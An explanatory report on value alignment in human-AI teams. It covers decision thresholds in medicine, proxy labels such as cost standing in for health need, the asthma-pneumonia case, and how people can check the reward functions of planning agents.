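# Value alignment in human-AI teams: does interpretability help people and models share objectives?

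## What does it mean for a person and a model to share an objective?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI model that contribute to the same decision or task, and the person usually has the final say. Examples include a doctor who consults a risk score and a programmer who hands work to a language model. The model may be very good at what its developers trained it to do and still be a poor partner, because that is rarely quite what the person cares about. Developers need something they can measure, so they replace the real goal with a proxy, such as the share of correct diagnoses in old records.

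Value alignment here means the match between the model's objective and the values of the decision-maker, the person in the team whose values should govern the decision. An agent's objective is whatever its choices serve to maximise. Developers may have written it down as a formula, or it may show only in the agent's behaviour. Interpretability research develops methods for making a model's workings understandable to people. A long-standing hope is that a person who can see how a model works will notice when its objective is wrong.

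### The pneumonia case

A patient arrives with a cough and a fever. A model estimates the probability of pneumonia from the patient's record, and a clinician decides whether to start treatment. The clinician can make two mistakes: treating someone who does not have pneumonia (a false alarm) or sending home someone who does (a miss). Real clinicians can also order a chest X-ray first, but this example leaves that out to keep the decision to yes or no. Suppose this clinician thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

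Researchers use several terms when they put numbers on such judgements. A loss is a penalty for a wrong output, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for somebody. A reward function scores states or actions, often as a weighted sum of features. For example, a delivery robot's reward function might add points for each parcel delivered and subtract points for each minute taken and each bump. An agent with a reward function plans its steps to get the highest total score. In each case, somebody has to choose the numbers, and a different choice can change what the model recommends.

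For the clinician, the numbers lead to a simple rule. Write p for the probability of pneumonia, c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative). Treating goes wrong only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Withholding treatment goes wrong only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Treating costs no more than withholding when

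p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

With losses of 1 and 9, the threshold is 0.1. For a patient whose probability is 0.3, treatment has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and no treatment has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the clinician should treat.

Suppose the developers tuned the model's recommendations for accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally, so the cut-off is 0.5 and the model recommends not treating this patient. Among a hundred such patients, treating none yields 70 correct decisions and 30 missed pneumonias, for a total harm of 270 by the clinician's weighting. Treating all of them yields 30 correct decisions and 70 false alarms, for a total harm of 70. Treating none is therefore more than twice as accurate but nearly four times as harmful by that weighting.

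The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which starts from four utilities, one for each combination of ill or healthy and treated or untreated. The two costs above are differences between those utilities. For a miss, the difference is what an ill patient loses by going untreated, and for a false alarm, it is what a healthy patient loses by being treated.

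*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that a threshold of one half is well motivated if both errors lose the same amount of welfare and the prediction model is correctly specified. In medicine, one error usually loses more welfare than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, the same ratio as in the pneumonia case.

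Clinicians from different countries, however, gave thresholds for the ovarian model that ran from 5% to 40%. A doctor who operates at 5% is acting as though a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who waits for 40% as though it were only one and a half times as bad. Two doctors can therefore accept the same probability for the same tumour and choose different operations without either being wrong about the medicine. A model with one fixed cut-off cannot match them both. Van Calster and colleagues add that the right weights may also depend on the patient's own preferences, which makes "the decision-maker's values" harder to define than the formula suggests.

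The opposite error can also be the worse one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donated kidneys, which can be kept on the usual allocation sequence or routed off it. Its main results use a penalty of 1 for wrongly keeping a kidney on the sequence and 0.5 for wrongly removing it. With these penalties, the model keeps a kidney on the sequence only when the probability that this is correct is at least two thirds.

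Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability. More than half the papers at each used it. Researchers at the third conference, on health, tended to use a measure of how well a model ranks patients. That measure avoids a fixed cut-off, but its drawback is that the spread of the model's scores determines how much each kind of error matters.

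Flores and colleagues also point out that developers rarely train directly on accuracy. They mostly train on smoother penalties such as log loss, which severely punishes confident wrong probabilities. Log loss is a weighted average of regret (the excess harm compared with perfect decisions) across every possible ratio of the harm from a false positive to the harm from a false negative, so it does not commit the model to any one ratio. That happens later, when somebody picks a model by its accuracy or sets a cut-off. A clinician who sees a probability of 0.3 can apply a personal threshold of 0.1, and the mismatch never reaches the patient. But if the screen shows only "do not treat", the advice already reflects somebody else's view of those harms.

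### Errors, mismatches and disagreements

Suppose the clinician sees "do not treat" and thinks it is wrong. The model could have made a factual error. Perhaps 30% of patients like this one have pneumonia, but the model's estimate is 4%. It would then recommend against treatment even at the clinician's own threshold of 10%. Better data or a better-fitted model would fix that error.

An objective mismatch is a difference between what the model maximises and what the decision-maker values. Here the model's output of 0.3 is correct, and the bad advice comes entirely from the cut-off of 0.5. More data will not help, because even a model with perfect probabilities would still give the same advice to every patient whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.5.

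The clinician and the model can also disagree even when the model's probabilities and objective are sound. For example, the model may output 0.05, which is right for patients with this record, while the clinician has heard crackles in the lungs that are not in the record and puts the probability at 0.2. Both apply the threshold of 0.1, so they reach opposite answers. The clinician may also just be mistaken. How often a person overrides a model is therefore not a measure of misalignment.

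Agreement is also weak evidence of a shared objective. The accuracy-tuned model and the clinician both favour treatment at a probability of 0.7 and oppose it at 0.05, so their different objectives would rarely show in a clinic where most cases are clear-cut. Two errors can also cancel out. If the model overestimates the 0.3 patient's risk as 0.6, it correctly recommends treatment even though both its probability and its objective are wrong.

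A single recommendation isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. Somebody has to look at the probability and the cut-off, or at how the model arrived at them. They can do this by opening up the model, but with enough patients whose true risk is known, an auditor could also work out the cut-off from the recommendations alone. The case for interpretability is strongest where such records are scarce or where the objective is too complicated to infer from behaviour.

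In this report, "alignment" refers only to objectives. A model can be fully aligned with a clinician and still contradict that clinician every day, if it weighs the consequences the same way but has better information. Some authors instead use the word for agreement between a model's outputs and human judgement, which would make a model that reproduces a clinician's mistakes well aligned.

Researchers do not agree on what it means for a person and a model to share an objective, or on what "value alignment" means more broadly. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that the definitions, when given, were "diverse and often shallow". Some authors use the term to mean coordinating objective functions, which is close to the sense used here. Others mean a fit between values and social norms, or state a broad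 aim with little indication of how to reach it. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process because values change with context and over time.

They also found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they propose keeping the terms distinct. In the pneumonia case, a value might be that nobody should die of a treatable infection. The goal that follows is to treat pneumonia early, and the preference is the 9-to-1 ratio. The threshold rule captures only the preference. If a clinician stated the ratio badly, as people often do when they put numbers on what they care about, a model that matched it perfectly would still be misaligned with the value behind it.

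### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An explanation gives a person information about why a model gave an output or what it is optimising. Developers can build a model that people can read directly, such as a score sheet that adds two points for fever and three for low blood oxygen. Or they can produce an explanation for an opaque model afterwards. For a large neural network that processes chest X-rays, this might be a heat map of the regions that affected the output or a set of similar past patients.

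Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes this distinction between transparency and post-hoc interpretation, then divides transparency into three kinds: a person might be able to work through the whole calculation by hand, attach a meaning to each part of it, or only understand how the training procedure behaves. Lipton doubts the common assumption that simple model types are readable and neural networks are not, because a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network. Terminology in the field is still inconsistent. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that review articles have universally failed to separate explaining a black box from designing a readable model.

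A clinician who reads the score sheet sees the calculation that produces the answer. A heat map is produced separately and may not reflect what the network does. Even a perfectly faithful heat map explains only where the 0.3 came from. It contains nothing about the cut-off of 0.5, so it can miss a mismatch in objectives there.

### From Wiener's warning to interpretability

The worry predates modern machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared learning machines to folk-tale magic that grants wishes literally. In one tale, a man wishes on a monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory that is programmed to maximize output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must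 make certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

Two less famous remarks in Wiener's article bear more directly on human-AI teams. He expected poor results whenever two very different agencies pursue a common purpose and the communication between them about that purpose is incomplete. He also observed that automation takes away the designer's and operator's understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions and what "the real tactical intentions" of its operations may be. People may then have the power to intervene but lack the information to know that they should. The clinician in the pneumonia case, for example, can override the model for any patient, but "do not treat" doesn't indicate which patients need an override.

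Lipton argued that people demand interpretability when a model's formal objective, usually predictive performance on test data, does not reflect the real consequences of using it. A company that hires with an algorithm wants productive staff and also wants to act ethically and legally, but developers typically cannot optimise for ethics and legality directly.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) published the version that researchers in this area most often build on. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formalised a problem. It listed mismatched objectives as one source of that incompleteness, alongside scientific understanding, safety, ethics and trade-offs between several goals. Its example of a mismatched objective is a clinical system that optimises for cholesterol control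 and ignores whether patients are likely to keep to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate incompleteness from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. The threshold rule can handle a probability of 0.3, but error bars won't reveal the bias that results when a harm is left out of the objective. They argue that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ran no experiment to test this argument, but they described three kinds of test that could. In the most demanding, real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their real task while researchers measure whether explanations improve the result. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and scores explanations by a formal measure, such as the size of a decision tree. For value alignment, tests of the most demanding kind were slow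 to appear. McKinlay and colleagues, whose search ended in November 2023, found only two studies in which people examined or interacted with a system to assess its alignment. One studied human-robot teams and focused mainly on trust. In the other, Sanneman and Shah distinguished feature alignment, whether the person and agent weigh the same things, from policy alignment, whether the same behaviour is best under both reward functions.

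## How do objectives come apart, and which mismatches can an explanation show?

In the pneumonia example, the model's probability was right and only the cut-off was wrong. Developers can also introduce a mismatch much earlier, when they decide what the model should predict.

### A proxy in place of the goal

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access to its inputs, scores and training objective. The algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred other patients above the 55th to their own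 doctors for consideration.

The stated aim was to find people with complex health needs. The label, the outcome a model learns to predict from past records, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, but when Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, they found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But its scores understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients' because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions,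 probably due to barriers to getting care and worse experiences with the health system. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A feature-importance display, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they move its predictions, would probably not have exposed this. Obermeyer and colleagues did not report one, but *Impact of multimorbidity on healthcare costs in patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025) did for a model of yearly healthcare costs in China. It used SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to what each contributes. The previous year's costs ranked highest, and the most important illnesses included heart failure, the after-effects of stroke, and chronic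 lung and kidney disease. The list suits that study, which set out to predict costs. But if somebody relabelled the list from "cost" to "health need", most doctors would still find it sensible, because sick people's care does cost more.

SHAP attributions add up to the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. If the model predicts dollars, every attribution is in dollars, even when the feature has a medical name. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 per chronic condition on one group of patients and $1,500 on another. A patient with three conditions in the first group and a patient with four in the second both cost $6,000. A model that relies on last year's spending gives them the same score, and the display correctly attributes both scores to that spending but doesn't show that one patient is sicker. An alert reader might still wonder why past bills, or the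 type of insurance (which also mattered in the Chinese model), should count so heavily in a measure of illness.

Reading the documentation of the training target would have been a quicker way to learn that the label is cost, but people in the industry already knew that. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, had judged them by how well they predicted cost. Choosing cost was also defensible, because the programme existed partly to save money. The missing check was a comparison of actual health between patients of different races with equal scores. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost, because it is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

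Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so someone checking only overall accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label mattered this much.

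The doctors in the loop corrected little of the problem, although they saw information from patients' health records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgement alone. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%.

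In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in healthcare and education about how they choose such labels. Participants weighed validity against other criteria, including how easy the target was to predict and explain. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the model. Another built a measure of student engagement from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it. The participant found a single "hard" outcome easier to defend, so the demand for a simple explanation moved the project towards a less valid target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed to help people choose a target. People use most tools, including those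 that explain models, after they have chosen one.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for whether a model predicts something other than what its developers intended. An auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not predict. The test rescales the model's scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison. It then checks whether the prediction errors are reliably smaller for the acceptable outcomes than for the other one.

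Coston's law-school example shows how little a readable model can reveal about its target. The model uses an admissions test score and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. Although both inputs look reasonable, the model's scores correlate more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22). Raw correlations can mislead, so Coston prefers the formal test, which the model passed for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive and may only mean that there is too little data, since 93% of the students in this dataset were white.

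The auditor also has to know which wrong target to suspect. An auditor testing for race would probably have cleared the health-care algorithm, because its average scores for Black and White patients were almost the same (the 52nd and 50th percentiles). To find the problem, the auditor had to check whether the scores tracked cost better than illness, which requires data on illness.

Without such data, developers may pick the worse of two models. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average on a scale from 4 to 20. One model used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode a document but have no readable meaning. Another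 used 396 readable criteria that the researchers had drawn up with admissions staff. The embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately, but the criteria model predicted the original scores more accurately. At the largest bias, the embedding model's top fifth of applicants included almost no women.

Here the readable criteria helped by limiting what the model could learn, even if nobody inspected it. They gave less protection when the bias favoured one of the criteria. When Isley and colleagues simulated labels that unfairly rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. The researchers add that labels biased against women could lower the weight on public service, if women do more of it. Someone reading the model would see the low weight, but it might equally be a deliberate choice by the admissions office.

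### A true pattern that misleads the decision

A target can also look right and still be wrong for the decision it is meant to inform. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model was a set of readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

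The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. The model had learned the risk of death under the care that patients normally received. The decision called for the risk of death if a patient went home. Write x for the patient's record and t for the type of care. The model estimates

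P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t),

while the clinician needs only P(death | x, t = home).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the rest stay at home, where 25% die. Their overall death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. Suppose also that half of the other patients go to hospital, where 8% die, and half stay at home, where 15% die, for an overall rate of 11.5%. A model trained on these records correctly ranks asthmatic patients as less likely to die. If a hospital used that ranking to decide whom to send home, it would send home the patients most likely to die at home. More records of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern, so this is a mismatch of objectives rather than a factual error.

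Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the same model good for health insurers, who want to forecast what happens under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77. The team assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which it knew how to fix. It decided not to use the networks because nobody could tell what other similar patterns they contained.

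Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a heat map for each of ten pairs of inputs. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression did (0.857 against 0.843), so readability did not reduce accuracy on this data. The asthma effect was easy to see. So were similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

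Checking the training target would not have revealed the problem, because the target was death from pneumonia, which everyone wanted to prevent. A ranking of inputs by importance would show that asthma mattered but might not show whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. A display that gives each input a plus or minus sign could reveal the problem, if it is faithful to the model.

Somebody then has to recognise the pattern as a danger. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 AAAS talk, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the asthma rule. The doctors said the pattern was probably real because such patients usually got care quickly. That explanation came from people who knew the hospitals. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and that readers will be tempted to treat them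 as causes. The asthma rule also stood out because asthma appeared to lower risk. If intensive care had only reduced the extra risk from asthma, the curve would have looked normal, but the model would still have understated the danger of sending these patients home.

A model's size also limits what an explanation can show. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and an expert can look through all of them. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same type, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They illustrated it with the six strongest terms for each of three patients.

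One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed found a related flaw without an explanation tool. The participant was building a model to flag people at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had tested only people who already seemed ill, so the records did not represent the patients the clinic would see. The participant noticed this by thinking about where the data came from, and the team abandoned the project when it could not find a fix.

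### Costs and goals that never enter the model

A feature-importance display, like the heat map in the pneumonia example, explains the probability but not the cut-off. A fully readable model also leaves out the cut-off unless its developers publish it as part of the model. If they instead weight errors by how serious they are during training, that weighting changes the scores, and a feature-importance display doesn't separate its effect from that of the medical evidence.

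The label doesn't help either, because a yes-or-no label for pneumonia is compatible with any view of how serious a missed case is. A person has to look at the loss and the cut-off, or at the pattern of outputs. One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study trained an essay-scoring model to maximise a standard measure of agreement with human graders, but the model almost never gave a perfect score. A teacher could have studied the features it rewarded in each essay and found them all reasonable. The problem showed up in the distribution of marks, and the participant switched to a measure that left students some chance of full marks.

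Missing goals are harder to spot than wrong costs, because a display does not show what the model does not predict. Doshi-Velez and Kim's cholesterol system, which ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment, could flawlessly list the factors that affect cholesterol. A doctor would notice the omission only by checking that list against a separate list of what matters. Developers who include several goals must also decide how much each one counts. The repaired label for the health-care algorithm combined illness and cost, and a ranking of inputs would not show how its developers had weighted the two.

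### Wrong expectations of the agent

A person may also give an agent the wrong objective, which the agent then pursues exactly. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that research on misspecified objectives has focused on the difficulty of writing reward functions and neglected a more basic cause: people choose instructions based on how they expect the agent to respond, and those expectations may be wrong.

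In one example, the owner of a household robot asks it for a cup of tea and expects it to fetch a ladder and take the good leaves from the cupboard. The owner does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request.

Mechergui and Sreedharan define a stated goal as misaligned with the true goal if the robot could carry out at least one sequence of actions that achieves everything in the stated goal but not everything in the true one. Whether an instruction is misaligned therefore depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as on the words. For example, "Make tea" would be aligned in a kitchen that contained only good leaves.

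The owner needs to know what the robot is going to do, or that it cannot climb. Showing the owner the robot's objective, "make tea", would not help and might falsely reassure them, because they did ask for tea.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method instead makes the robot responsible for finding out what the owner wants. The owner supplies a plan, which the robot may be unable to carry out, and the robot works out what state the owner expects the plan to produce. That state contains everything the owner wants, along with incidental facts such as where the ladder ends up. If the robot can bring about the whole state in some other way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers it estimates will be most useful. A general question such as "Is tea all you need?" would fail because people do not think to mention things they cannot imagine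 being otherwise, such as that tea should contain water.

The method needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. It saved few questions in block-stacking problems, where in one case it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7. The researchers tested the method with a simulated user rather than people. They simulated the user by deleting parts of the goal and of the planning model, and the simulated user answered every question correctly. The method also assumes that the robot already knows what the user believes about it, which may be the hardest thing to find out in a real home.

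Wrong expectations can also cause problems with predictive models. A clinician who takes the pneumonia model's "risk of death" to mean the risk if the patient goes home makes much the same mistake as the robot's owner. One sentence explaining that the figure assumes normal hospital care would do more to correct this than a list of features.

### What each kind of explanation can reveal

| Source of mismatch | Feature-importance display | Readable model | Look at the training target | What else a person needs |
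|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy label, such as cost in place of need | Little: the inputs look sensible, though past costs may raise a question | Odd inputs or weights, but not whether biased labels produced them | The name of the proxy, but not whom it harms | Data on the real goal, compared across groups at equal scores |
| True pattern that misleads the decision, such as asthma | The pattern, if the display shows direction and is faithful | The pattern, if the model is small enough to read | Nothing: the label looks right | Knowledge of how past care shaped the records |
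| Error costs left out | Nothing | Nothing, unless it includes the cut-off | Nothing from the label alone; the loss and cut-off do show it | The decision-maker's own view of each error |
| Goals left out | Nothing: a missing goal has no row | At most, that no part of the model relates to the goal | Which outcomes the label covers | A separate list of what matters |
| Wrong expectations of the agent | Little: it explains a choice but not what the agent cannot do | The agent's limits, if the model includes its possible actions | The stated goal, which may falsely reassure | The agent's plan and its limits, in advance |

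## How can a person check what an agent with a reward function is optimising?

In the pneumonia case, the balance between the two kinds of error sat in a cut-off outside the model. A planning agent usually has that balance inside its reward function, which often takes the form

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each φ is a feature of the situation s, such as how long a step takes, and each w is the weight on that feature. Someone who can read the weights can see the whole objective, but it is harder to work out what the agent will do with it.

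Suppose a delivery robot can take any of three routes. The table shows each route's scores for time saved and hazard avoided, where higher is better. The person weights time at 0.4 and hazard at 0.6, while the robot weights them at 0.45 and 0.55.

| Route | Time saved | Hazard avoided | Total by the person's weights | Total by the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
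| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

B has the highest total for both the person and the robot, so the robot does what the person wants. If roadworks closed B, the person would choose C but the robot would take A, the most hazardous of the three. The person would have had no warning of this, even after watching the robot take B every day for a month.

### Ways of explaining a reward function

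The most direct way to explain a reward function is to list its features and their weights. The list is complete, but people find it difficult to work out what behaviour the numbers lead to. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) studies how to tell whether a reward function captures what a person wants. In its user study, participants tried to pick the reward functions that would make an agent behave better. When they saw only the functions, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Success rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each function matched a person's preferences. Three participants got everything right from the functions alone, so reading them does work for some people. Most participants preferred a version that added a visual display, and a common complaint was that the score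 was not enough by itself.

An abstraction groups related features under a broader heading. A robot with separate weights for kerbs, traffic, crowds and wet ground might present them all as "safety". This gives the person less to read, but it can hide a mismatch. In the route example, "safety matters somewhat more than speed" is true of both the person and the robot, so that summary would not reveal how their objectives differ.

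Other explanations show the agent's behaviour instead of the weights, for instance in clips that start from different situations. Their usefulness depends largely on which situations the designers choose. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judged whether its updated policy (its rule for choosing actions) was better than the old one. Some saw no demonstration. Others saw the agent act in the same situation as before, in a random one, or in one that the researchers' software had picked because the two policies differed there in an informative way. The last kind significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped. Similarly, a clip of the delivery robot helps the person only if it shows what the robot does when B is closed. However, the software could find informative situations because it had both policies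 to compare. A robot has no such record of a person's preferences, so it must learn something about them before it can search for situations where its behaviour departs from them.

A viewer can learn more about a reward function by comparing two courses of action. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that takes a stretch of the agent's behaviour, generates an alternative that begins in the same state, and shows the average reward for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight on earns +4 and one that swerves towards the next lane earns +2, so a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. The method compares whole stretches of behaviour because changing a single state could produce a situation that no sequence of actions could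 reach.

The method searches for alternatives that do well on six criteria. An alternative should differ clearly in reward from the original, stay close to it, and be something the agent might plausibly do. It should also begin at a moment when the choice of action matters, be short, and differ from the examples the viewer has already seen. None of these criteria refers to the viewer's own values. In the route example, the robot's totals differ most between B and C, which the person and the robot rank in the same order. They disagree about A and C, but the robot's totals for those routes differ by only 0.2, so a search for large differences in reward would tend to miss that pair.

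Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They generated 1,000 contrasts and trained a neural network, as a stand-in for a human reader, to predict rewards from them. The contrasts brought the network's predictions closer to the reward function on behaviour it had not seen, though the match was still imperfect. The contrasts therefore contain usable information, but the test involved no people, so it does not show whether a person could extract that information from a handful of examples.

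### Feature alignment and policy alignment

To find out whether any of these explanations works, researchers need a measure of how close two reward functions are. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined four. They collected scores on all four in an experiment with people, then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying quantities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. They found feature alignment, which concerns the features and weights, and policy alignment, which concerns the behaviour that follows from them. Other components may exist, because a factor analysis can only find structure in the measures it includes, and this one included only four. Still, the split explains the route example.

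A later experiment by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each kind. For features, they list each party's pairwise comparisons of importance, then divide the number that the two lists share by the number of different comparisons across both. If a person ranks hazard above time and time above noise, while a robot ranks hazard above noise and noise above time, they share two of four different comparisons (hazard above time and hazard above noise), so the score is 0.5.

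The policy measure is

1 − [R(best) − R(chosen)] / [R(best) − R(worst)].

R is the reward function used as the standard, and "chosen" is the behaviour being tested. The score is 1 for the best possible behaviour and 0 for the worst. Sanneman and colleagues used the score to check whether people had understood an agent, with the agent's reward function as the standard. It can also be used to test an agent's behaviour against a person's reward function.

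The delivery robot is scored here against the person's weights. There are only two features, and the person and the robot both rank hazard above time, so the feature score is 1 whichever routes are open. With B open, the policy score is also 1. With B closed, the policy score drops to 0 even though the weights have not changed, because the robot picks A, the worse of the two remaining routes by the person's weights.

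A common measure of similarity between two sets of weights is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when the weights are proportional. The person and the delivery robot score 0.995. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, prove that for any score below 1, however close, there is no limit to how much reward the user could lose by the robot's choice. A small change in weights often leaves the robot's route unchanged, but at some point a small change sends the robot round the other side of an obstacle.

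The extreme cases might be rare in practice, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations of a mobile robot, a car and a robot arm that serves drinks. They drew random weights for imaginary users and compared them with other random weights. The correlation between how similar the weights were and how much reward the user would get averaged only 0.41 to 0.45 in the three settings, and varied widely between users and tasks.

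Judging the robot by its behaviour has the opposite weakness, because good behaviour in one environment may not carry over to another. The correlation between reward in a training task and reward in a test task averaged less than 0.5 for the mobile robot and the car, compared with 0.80 for the drinks robot. Someone who checks only the delivery robot's weights, or only its route on an ordinary day, could therefore miss a serious mismatch.

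### How much can people take in?

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of reward explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied the number of features in the reward function and measured how well people understood it and how high their workload was. With more features, people understood less and had a higher workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions produced better understanding than any other type of explanation except direct information. When there were many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

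*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a doctoral thesis on explaining agents' objectives to the people who teach them, extended these experiments. Sanneman varied the number of features, the number of tasks a person had to do while receiving the explanation, and the number of agents sharing the work. The results again pointed to a trade-off between complete information and workload, and abstractions helped only when they suited the task and the user. Participants also rated scenarios with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to follow than a few agents with complicated ones.

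People had designed the abstractions in the 2022 study by hand. Sanneman and colleagues generated theirs automatically with the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. Here it assigns each situation X to a group Z so as to maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where Y is the reward and I measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The first term favours groups that predict the reward well. The second penalises fine detail, and a larger β gives fewer, broader groups.

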